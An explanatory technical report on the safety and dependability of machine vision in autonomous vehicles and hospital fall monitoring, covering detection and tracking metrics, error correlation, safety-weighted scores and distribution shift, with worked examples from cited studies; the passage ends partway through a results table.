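# Safety and Dependability of Machine Vision in Autonomous Navigation and Healthcare Monitoring

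## What does machine vision do in a vehicle and at a bedside?

Machine vision is software that uses camera images to identify objects, locate them and determine how they are moving. Vehicles use it to steer and brake. Hospitals and care homes use it to watch for falls and, in some products, to measure vital signs without touching the patient. Nearly all current systems rely on machine learning. Engineers fit a model to a large set of labelled examples and then apply it to new images, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

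Machine vision systems in vehicles and at bedsides have much the same structure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes such systems in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects in the recording, planning software compares possible futures and picks an action, and controllers carry it out. Software runs all four stages in a self-driving car, but in a hospital room it usually stops at an alert, and a nurse decides and acts.

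### One frame in a vehicle

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 25 metres ahead is walking towards its path. Each camera frame is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first step is object detection, in which a neural network processes the grid and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list doesn't describe movement because it comes from a single still frame.

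Tracking adds the movement, by linking detections over time so that each object keeps one identity, position and velocity. In the usual arrangement, as Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025) explain in *To New Beginnings*, a survey of perception software for vehicles, a separate tracker takes the detector's boxes and matches each one to an object it already holds. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be by now and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

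new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy than the prediction. Suppose a tenth of a second ago the pedestrian was 2.85 metres from the car's path and approaching it at 1.5 metres per second, so the prediction is now 2.70 metres. If the new frame gives 2.65 metres and K is 0.4, the estimate becomes 2.68 metres. If the detector finds nothing in this frame, the tracker can carry the prediction forward for a while, so one missed detection (a real object that the system does not report) does not necessarily matter.

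Motion prediction extends the pedestrian's track into the future. At 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian will reach the car's path in about 1.8 seconds, at the same time as the car. The planner therefore computes a trajectory that includes braking, and the controller converts it into brake pressure and steering angle.

The car has little time for any of this. It travels almost 14 metres per second and needs about another 14 metres to stop under hard braking (7 metres per second squared). If the brakes engage half a second after the pedestrian starts to cross, the car stops within 21 metres. If they engage after a full second, it needs 28 metres, but the pedestrian is only 25 metres away.

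Some vehicles replace these separate stages with an end-to-end system, which maps raw sensor data directly to a planned path and sometimes to the controls. Stratil and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two designs. In a modular pipeline, engineers can inspect every intermediate result, but detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction, and useful context is lost between stages. An end-to-end network avoids the divisions between stages, but it is hard to train and hard to validate, because it does not output explicit objects that anyone could check.

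The robotaxi company Waymo combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained as a whole, that still produces explicit objects as intermediate outputs. A separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory the model proposes. Tesla has a reputation for the opposite approach, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the companies is greatly exaggerated.

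### Confidence thresholds and overlap

A detector produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects, and most of the boxes have low scores. Engineers set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. For example, in one frame a detector might score three real road users, a car (0.95), a cyclist (0.72) and a half-hidden pedestrian (0.38). It might also score two things that are not road users, a person on a bus-shelter poster (0.55) and a shadow (0.31).

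| Threshold | Reported | Missed detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | car, cyclist | 1 (pedestrian) | 0 |
| 0.50 | car, cyclist, poster | 1 (pedestrian) | 1 |
| 0.35 | car, cyclist, poster, pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | all five | 0 | 2 |

As the threshold falls, missed detections fall or stay level, and false detections (reports of something that is not there) rise or stay level. No threshold eliminates both in this frame. A better detector would separate the scores more cleanly, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

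Where to put it depends on what each error costs. Suppose the scores have good calibration, meaning that of all the objects scored 0.3, about 30% are real. For an object with score p, ignoring it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and reacting to it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Reacting is the cheaper choice whenever

p > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

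If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. Few designers could accept one that low, because a car that brakes for shadows risks being hit from behind, and nurses who get an alert every few minutes may stop responding. False alarms are therefore worse than they first appear, and the calculation also fails if the scores are badly calibrated.

A detection must also be in the right place. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 5,000, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The shared area is 40 × 100 = 4,000, the total is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is also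 20 pixels too low, the shared area drops to 40 × 80 = 3,200, the total rises to 6,800, and the IoU is 0.47. Under the common rule that a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5, the second box counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed. Yet that box covers nearly two thirds of the true one, and either box would probably be accurate enough for a driver.

### What radar and lidar add

A camera records colour and texture in fine detail but does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size or from a second camera. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves, which also give the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and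 traffic-light colours, and radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo has a stake in the matter because it sells rides in cars that carry all three sensors and competes with Tesla, which relies on cameras. The physical differences between the sensors are not in dispute, but people disagree about whether software can make up for a missing sensor, which depends partly on how engineers combine the readings.

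### Who is driving

Two quite different products can use the same pipeline. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, separates them by sorting driving features into levels from 0 to 5.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 feature controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must remain fully engaged in the driving task at all times, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no limits of place or weather.

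Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the level of automation and the domain together as a promise from the developer to the public.

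Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes and makes turns, but it is still driver assistance. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how the company advertises the feature to drivers in their late eighties and nineties, and quotes a trial lawyer who objects that slow reactions or poor eyesight also make someone "a poor backup for the software". Unsupervised driving in customers' cars was still a plan in October 2026. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company intended to allow it only within the mapped areas that its robotaxis serve, which would be a narrow operational design domain.

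### One frame in a hospital room

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a monitoring system on a cancer ward in South Korea. A fisheye camera on the ceiling films a room with four or five beds. Software on a central server computes a skeleton for each person in the video frames, a stick figure whose points mark the joints. It classifies the person's action as a fall or not from the skeleton's angles and how they change over successive frames. Since several patients share the room, it uses the location of the beds to tell them apart. The system issues an alert when a person is lying on the floor, sitting on the floor, squatting, or bending at the waist. The video window for that room then enlarges on a screen at the nurses' station. A nurse looks, and goes to the bedside if the patient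 needs help.

*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, used in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease. Its camera emits near-infrared light so that it works in the dark, and it also measures distance. It records five frames a second, locates 18 points on the body and processes the data inside the sensor. *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues, 2026) describes a US hospital platform that estimates the probability that a patient is in bed, in a chair or walking about. The platform also keeps a risk state for each patient and sends an alert when that state changes from green to yellow or red. This alert can come before a fall, unlike one triggered by detecting a patient on the floor.

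Measuring vital signs involves different steps after the first. The software can find a patch of skin and estimate the pulse from small changes in its brightness or colour, a method called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). It can also find the chest and count breaths by tracking its movement. The software outputs a number and triggers an alert if that number leaves a set range.

In all of these systems, the software normally finishes by notifying someone. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, the protocol for an observational study in Swedish hospitals, states that a comparable system, which uses motion sensors instead of cameras, starts no clinical action and that staff decide whether, how and when to respond.

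The main difference between the sectors is whether a person has time to check the system's output. An automated vehicle has to act on a detection within a second or so, which leaves no time for a check. A ward monitor can send its output to a nurse, who has seconds or minutes to judge it and can dismiss most false alerts with a glance at the video. The nurse is a much weaker safeguard against missed detections. If the system misses a fall, no alert arrives, and the patient stays on the floor unless someone happens to be watching the screen. Driver assistance falls between the two, because a person supervises but has only a second or so to intervene.

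### Accuracy, reliability and safety

A system is accurate if it is right on average, reliable if it is right each time someone needs it, and safe if it causes no unacceptable harm even when it is wrong. A system can have one of these properties without having the others.

If 100 pedestrians each appear in 20 frames, a detector with 99% accuracy misses 20 of the 2,000 appearances. Those misses might be spread over 20 people, one frame each, in which case the tracker would fill every gap. Or they might all be of one person in dark clothing, whom the detector never finds. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the detector is reliable only in the first.

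Safety is a property of the whole system, not of the detector alone. A vision system can miss a pedestrian without causing harm if lidar detects the person and the car brakes. At a bedside, even a bed-exit alarm that never fails can't protect a patient when every nurse is too busy to respond. For this reason, Hodge and colleagues start from the hazards of the complete system and work back to what each component must achieve. They add that deciding when a system is "acceptably safe" is not straightforward, and that the methods for deciding vary widely between fields.

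### Distribution shift

All these properties hold under particular conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of the data's statistics changes. Here, x is the input image and y is the correct label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the image, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a vision model may learn from daytime images and then run at night, when the correct label for a pedestrian is the same but contrast and brightness are different. The same thing happens on a ward when staff dim the lights, or when a patient pulls a thick blanket over the outline that the software needs.

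Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the members of each class look the same as before. A detector trained in a suburb with few cyclists will tend to miss more of them in a city centre full of them, because its training made it less likely to label a doubtful case as a cyclist. On wards, the class of interest often becomes rarer instead, and a larger share of alerts is false. Suppose a fall detector catches 90% of falls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless video clips. On a ward where 100 clips in 10,000 show a fall, it produces 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so nearly half its alerts are real. On a ward with 10 falls in 10,000 clips, it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only one alert in twelve is real, even though the software and the appearance of falls are unchanged. In the extreme case, a class is entirely new, such as a type of vehicle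 that did not exist when engineers collected the data.

Under concept shift, the distribution of images, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), changes. A model that labels a right turn at a red light as permitted is correct at most junctions in California and wrong at most junctions in New York City, even if the images are identical. Similarly, a patient squatting beside the bed warranted an alert on the Korean cancer ward, but on a rehabilitation ward the patient may be exercising.

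An operational design domain guards against some of these shifts, but not all, by excluding conditions that the designers did not prepare for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. If a car is built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, and the developer has made no promise about it. The promise does cover a rare European sign, but the training set may contain too few pictures of that sign for the model to have learned to recognise it.

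## How are detection and tracking errors measured, and which ones endanger people?

Engineers measure detection errors by comparing a system's output with recordings in which people have marked every object. A detection counts as correct if it matches a marked object closely enough, for example with an IoU of at least 0.5. Each marked object can be matched only once, so a second box on the same pedestrian is a false detection. Two ratios follow from the counts:

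precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed objects)

Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. Medical studies usually use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision.

### Average precision for ten detections

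Suppose a set of test images contains ten pedestrians and a detector outputs ten boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident. Each row gives the precision and recall if the confidence threshold were set just below that box's score.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.91 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 |
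| 0.84 | no | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.77 | yes | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 0.66 | yes | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.52 | no | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | no | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.24 | yes | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Average precision condenses the table into one number. For each level of recall, it takes the best precision available at that level or a higher one, and then averages over the levels. Here that is 1.00 for the first three levels, 0.83 for the next two, then 0.75 and 0.70. The detector never reaches a recall of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, so those levels count as zero:

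average precision = (3 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.83 + 0.75 + 0.70) ÷ 10 = 0.61

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of a detector's average precision over all object classes. If a detector scores 0.80 for cars and 0.50 for cyclists, its mAP over those two classes is 0.65.

Because mAP is an average across classes, a strong result for cars can offset a weak one for cyclists. The score also covers every confidence threshold, while a vehicle uses only one. At a threshold of 0.60, this detector would miss half the pedestrians, but its mAP of 0.64 doesn't show that.

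### Tracking scores

For video, the traditional score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) ÷ true objects

Each count is a total over all frames, so a pedestrian visible for 100 frames adds 100 to the number of true objects. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives an object a different identity from the one it had when last matched.

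Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, objected that MOTA depends far more on detection than on keeping identities straight. They proposed higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), the geometric mean of two parts:

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of correct, missed and false detections. Association accuracy measures how much the predicted track and the object's true track overlap over the whole video, averaged over all correct detections. The final score is an average over 19 thresholds for how closely a predicted box must fit the object.

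Suppose a tracker finds a pedestrian in all 100 frames, with boxes that fit perfectly, but changes the person's identity halfway through. MOTA is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. Detection accuracy is 1, but association accuracy is 0.5 because each predicted track covers half of the true one, so HOTA is 0.71.

MOTA and HOTA do not measure how misses are grouped. If a tracker misses a pedestrian in 20 of 100 frames but keeps the same identity, both scores are 0.80 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At ten frames per second, 20 consecutive misses would leave the pedestrian undetected for two seconds.

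### Where the error is

All these scores weight errors of the same type equally. Average precision in the table would be 0.61 whether the three missed pedestrians were all on a pavement 80 metres away or one of them was a child in the lane. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) likewise point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that missing a distant parked car that covers only a few pixels lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that is braking hard just ahead.

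Average recall may improve without any improvement for the objects that matter most, such as those close to the car. In an experiment in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), enlarging the input images from 320 to 640 pixels raised overall recall from 0.29 to 0.42, but recall within 10 metres of the car stayed at 0.65.

A system can also endanger people by detecting an object but misjudging its position. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) measured the errors of an open-source driving system on real recordings and then reproduced them in a simulator. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. The camera-only version detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar version did, but its position estimates were so poor that the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. This never happened with lidar. The software is several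 years old, so the result is weak evidence about today's cameras, but it shows that systems with similar detection rates can differ greatly in safety.

### How long a miss lasts

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and a detector has 90% recall in each frame. If misses are independent of one another, like rolls of a die, the chance of missing an object for a full second is

0.1^10 = 10^−10

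Now suppose that 1% of objects stay invisible throughout, because of glare for instance, and that the detector finds the rest in about 91% of frames. Overall recall is still 90%, but the chance of missing an object for a full second becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.09^10 ≈ 10^−2

This is 100 million times higher. If a car passes 1,000 pedestrians a day and each is in view for one second, the first calculation predicts one complete miss in about 27,000 years, while the second predicts ten a day.

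The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when no object is permanently invisible but the detector is more likely to miss an object it has just missed. If a detector misses 10% of objects in any one frame, but 80% of those it missed in the previous frame, the chance of it missing an object ten frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.8^9, or about 1.3%.

Real misses are likely to be correlated, because whatever hides an object in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. *TRIM* (2026) describes perception failures as often developing gradually, as an object becomes more hidden, a sensor degrades or a scene grows more complex. It also calls missed objects a silent failure, because the planner gets no sign that anything is missing. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that errors in estimated distance are correlated unless there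 are strong arguments against it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says engineers can support a claim of independence by using different kinds of sensors with software trained on separate data. Otherwise they should split the test data by common cause and estimate a failure rate for each cause.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light. They varied how often the car detected the vehicle and how long each gap in detection lasted. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and when gaps were short the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

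### Weighting errors by their consequences

Researchers have proposed many scores that give dangerous errors more weight. The simplest weights each object by the inverse of its distance, so a pedestrian at 10 metres counts five times as much as one at 50. But distance is only a rough measure of danger, because a car close behind that is driving away poses no threat. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses criticality, meaning how necessary it is to perceive an object to avoid a dangerous situation.

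Measures of criticality often include time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *EPSM* (2025) combines it with the likely severity of a crash. If the gap to an undetected car closes at 10 metres per second, a collision is five seconds away at 50 metres and one second away at 10 metres. A score based on time to collision therefore gives the miss more weight at 10 metres than at 50, while recall counts it the same at both distances.

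Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, converted errors into physical effort. For a missed object moving at a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 2.1 metres per second squared to stop before a stationary object 50 metres ahead, which is gentle. At 25 metres it must brake at 4.6, and at 15 metres at 8.9, which is more than most drivers ever use. The score for a miss is the highest braking required while the object remains undetected. The score for a false detection is the average needless braking multiplied by how long the detection lasts. One false detection that a tracker followed for 19 seconds would have slowed the car by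 26 km/h.

By these measures, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for concern. The remaining errors can change how systems compare. On nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, one system produced 36,239 false car tracks and another produced 40,172. The system with fewer false tracks would have caused about 50% more needless braking, because its false tracks lasted longer. On a second dataset, the system with fewer false tracks also caused less needless braking. The calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding failures worth examining rather than for certifying a system.

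### The planner-based score PKL

Philion and colleagues took a different approach and let a planner decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. The network runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. The score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far apart the two predictions are:

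PKL = sum over future moments of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of each future position given the true objects, and Q is the probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

For example, a planner might choose only between braking and continuing. With a pedestrian ahead, it gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car, the probabilities don't change, so the divergence is 0.

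Philion and colleagues then asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in each of 75 scenes where PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score ranked the two sets differently. The nuScenes score combines mAP with the accuracy of each matched box's position, size, direction and speed. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. Some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger, not crash rates.

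### Do weighted scores change the ranking?

PKL and mAP rank detectors differently mainly when the detectors are good. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Its rank correlation with mAP, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.93 across all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. Both scores separate poor detectors from good ones, but they could favor different detectors when a developer is choosing between two good ones.

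More recent work also finds that conventional and safety-focused scores can disagree. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors using a score that checks whether each predicted box covers the side of the object facing the car and is no farther away than the real object. PGD and BEVFusion, which were strong on conventional scores, looked weaker on this one. The researchers also retrained an end-to-end driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects. Its nuScenes detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, but the collision rate of its planned paths fell by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

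A different ranking is an improvement only if it predicts collisions better, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The table gives correlations with collisions from two simulation studies. The first is an earlier experiment that Liao and colleagues cite in support of their score. The second is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car.

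| Score | Liao and colleagues | Schreier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Near-side coverage, combined with the nuScenes score | 0.93 | – |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | – | 0.96 |
| Difference between planned paths | – | 0.77 |

Plain average precision did much better in the second study, possibly because half of the 16 detectors were copies saved midway through training, and a wide spread in detector quality makes any reasonable score look good, as it did for PKL. In both studies, the best predictor was a simple geometric score that needs no planner. The planner-based score came last, but it measured the distance between two paths and was not PKL.

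Other evidence suggests caution about comparing paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examined eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between the error in their planned paths on recorded data and how well they drove in simulation. A composite score that included safety correlated strongly with simulated driving performance, at 0.90. The study tested planners, not detectors, but the difficulty is similar because the size of an error does not determine whether it leads to a collision.

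The main objection to planner-based scores is that they depend on the chosen planner. Piazzoni and colleagues argued in 2023 that no perception score generalises easily to every driving policy, because one policy may handle false detections well and wrong labels badly, while another does the reverse. PKL's planner also has no route, so at a junction it may have no basis for choosing between left and right. Guo and colleagues found that at night one camera-based detector's mAP fell from 0.30 to 0.08, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22, possibly because quieter streets made planning easier. A company can partly avoid this problem by using its own planner, but it would have to recalculate the scores whenever the planner changed, and outsiders could not compare them with anyone else's.

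### How trackers repair errors and create them

A tracker can remove many of a detector's errors before they reach the planner. When the detector briefly misses an object, the tracker predicts where the object should be, but it must eventually drop an object that stays undetected. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, the tracker drops that vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

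A tracker with a longer memory would bridge longer gaps in detection, but it would also retain false detections for longer. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated from German motorway data that a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it causes more than a second of hard braking. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm leads to a serious rear-end collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. A tracker that prolongs a brief false detection beyond a second can therefore make a harmless error dangerous.

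Many trackers suppress phantoms by waiting for confirmation. Schreier and colleagues' simulated car ignored each object until it had been tracked for four consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, that adds at least 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The delay is longer when the detector misses objects more often. If misses are independent, a detector with 90% recall has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of detecting an object in all of the first four frames, compared with 6% at 50% recall.

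Confirmation can also delay the response to an object that the car has already detected. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late.

Velocity estimates are especially error-prone because the tracker calculates them from successive positions. If it uses only the last two, as in Schreier and colleagues' system, a position error of 0.3 metres over a tenth of a second produces a speed error of 3 metres per second, twice the walking speed of the pedestrian in the earlier example. A Kalman filter smooths out these errors, but it also responds more slowly when someone actually stops or starts running. The tracker can also swap the identities of two pedestrians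 when they cross paths, and may then assign the motion of the one walking away to the one about to step into the road. In a shared hospital room, the same mistake could attach an alert to the wrong patient.

How much tracking errors matter for safety depends on the situation. Luiten and colleagues suggested that a driver-assistance system needs to detect every pedestrian and avoid false detections, and that linking the detections correctly over time may matter less. In 2020 simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, frequent short losses did little harm when the car was following another vehicle, which was already in its path. In a second scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector found the person in every frame (100% recall), but the tracker sometimes lost the track and started a new one. As the chance of losing the track approached 50% per frame, the car could no longer estimate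 the pedestrian's velocity, so it did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake.

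## How much accuracy is lost when conditions differ from the training data?

The loss depends heavily on which condition changes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-daylight images from BDD100K, a public collection of American driving video, and tested them on ACDC, a Swiss collection filmed in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average scores hardly fell in fog, but they fell by roughly a quarter in rain and snow and by more than half at night.

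The table gives each detector's mAP on clear daytime images and its percentage drop in other conditions. The three YOLO models process an image in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

| Detector | mAP, clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
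| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The losses also differ greatly between classes. Each range below runs from the least affected detector to the most affected.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,000 |
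| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 829 |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 22 |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 57 |

The last column gives a reason to distrust the overall figure for night. Because mAP weights every class equally, the 79 buses and trucks determine half of the night score, although they make up less than 3% of the objects. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks, and finding one more would have raised its truck recall by 4.5 percentage points. For cars and people alone, the average loss at night is 27–39% rather than 50–63%.

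The average for fog, by contrast, understates the loss in accuracy. Every detector scored worse on people in fog, but better scores on buses, and in some cases trucks, offset the loss. The fog images contain only 23 buses.

ACDC also differs from BDD100K in country and camera, and the study includes no test on clear daytime ACDC images, which would separate those effects from the effect of weather. Average scores hardly changed on the fog images, which involve the same change of country and camera, so that change probably explains only a small part of the loss at night. This isn't certain, because the fog images may show easier scenes.

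The detectors are also small. Mahin and colleagues trained them on a workstation graphics card, while a carmaker can train larger networks on far more images. DETR was already weak in clear daylight, so its 63% loss is weak evidence of how much accuracy better transformers would lose.

### How many people the detectors missed

The share of people a detector misses is one minus its recall at the confidence threshold used in the test. A 35% fall in mAP does not mean that the detector misses 35% of people.

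| Detector | People missed, clear day | People missed, night |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 55% | 75% |
| YOLOv8m | 46% | 68% |
| YOLO11m | 45% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41% | 61% |
| DETR | 45% | 69% |

Darkness added between 19 and 24 misses per 100 people. Other conditions added fewer. Faster R-CNN missed 47% of people in fog, 52% in rain and 44% in snow. These are misses in single images, and many of the people were probably small and far away, so the figures don't show how many pedestrians a car would fail to detect before reaching them. But even in good daytime conditions, these detectors missed more than four people in ten, so the daytime results are a poor baseline.

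### Changing one condition at a time

Moving from BDD100K to ACDC changes several conditions at once. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied them separately in VISTA, a simulator that turns real recordings into drivable scenes. They changed the setting (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of other road user (cars or animals).

The driving software was end-to-end, so the results measure driving rather than detection. A run succeeded if the car completed 200 steps at 30 frames a second, just under seven seconds, without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road. The table gives the average drop in success rate relative to each network's own training conditions.

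| What changed | Loss of success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |
| Rural to urban + day to night | 29% |
| Autumn to summer + day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer + day to night | 81% |
| Rural to urban + dry to rain + cars to animals | 22% |
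| Rural to urban + spring to summer + day to night | 73% |
| Spring to summer + day to night + cars to animals | 83% |

The losses from single changes did not predict the losses from combined changes. Moving to a city and driving at night each reduced the success rate to about 69% of its original value. If the two effects were independent, together they would leave 0.69 × 0.69 = 48%, a loss of 52%, but the measured loss was only 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes edges visible again. Combining a new season with darkness caused a far larger loss.

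Networks also failed when conditions became easier for a human, because the new conditions were unfamiliar to the network. Accuracy fell by 67% when networks trained on night images were tested in daylight, a larger drop than in the reverse case.

The seasonal figures call for some caution because networks that started from different seasons also had different amounts of training, and the autumn network that Mallak and Maalouf describe had learned from a single recording. That may explain part of the 85% loss between autumn and spring. The small effect of animals also does not show whether a detector would recognise a deer, since a car can often stay in its lane for seven seconds without recognising anything.

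For networks with no prior training on other images, the first change in conditions usually reduced the success rate most. The best of them, a vision transformer, succeeded in 100% of runs under its training conditions, 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. In both this study and the ACDC test, night reduced performance greatly and rain reduced it less, although the two studies used different software and measures.

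### Corrupted images, moved sensors and other robots

Detectors can also be used from a new viewpoint or on a new machine. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 competition on such changes, which drew 143 teams. The competition had five tasks, each comparing the teams' entries with a standard baseline.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
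| Answer questions about driving scenes from corrupted camera images | Overall score out of 100 | 43.5 | 61.0 |
| Detect objects after the lidar moves to a new position on the car | mAP | 0.605 | 0.784 |
| Find the aerial image that matches a written description | Correct at first attempt | 25% | 38% |
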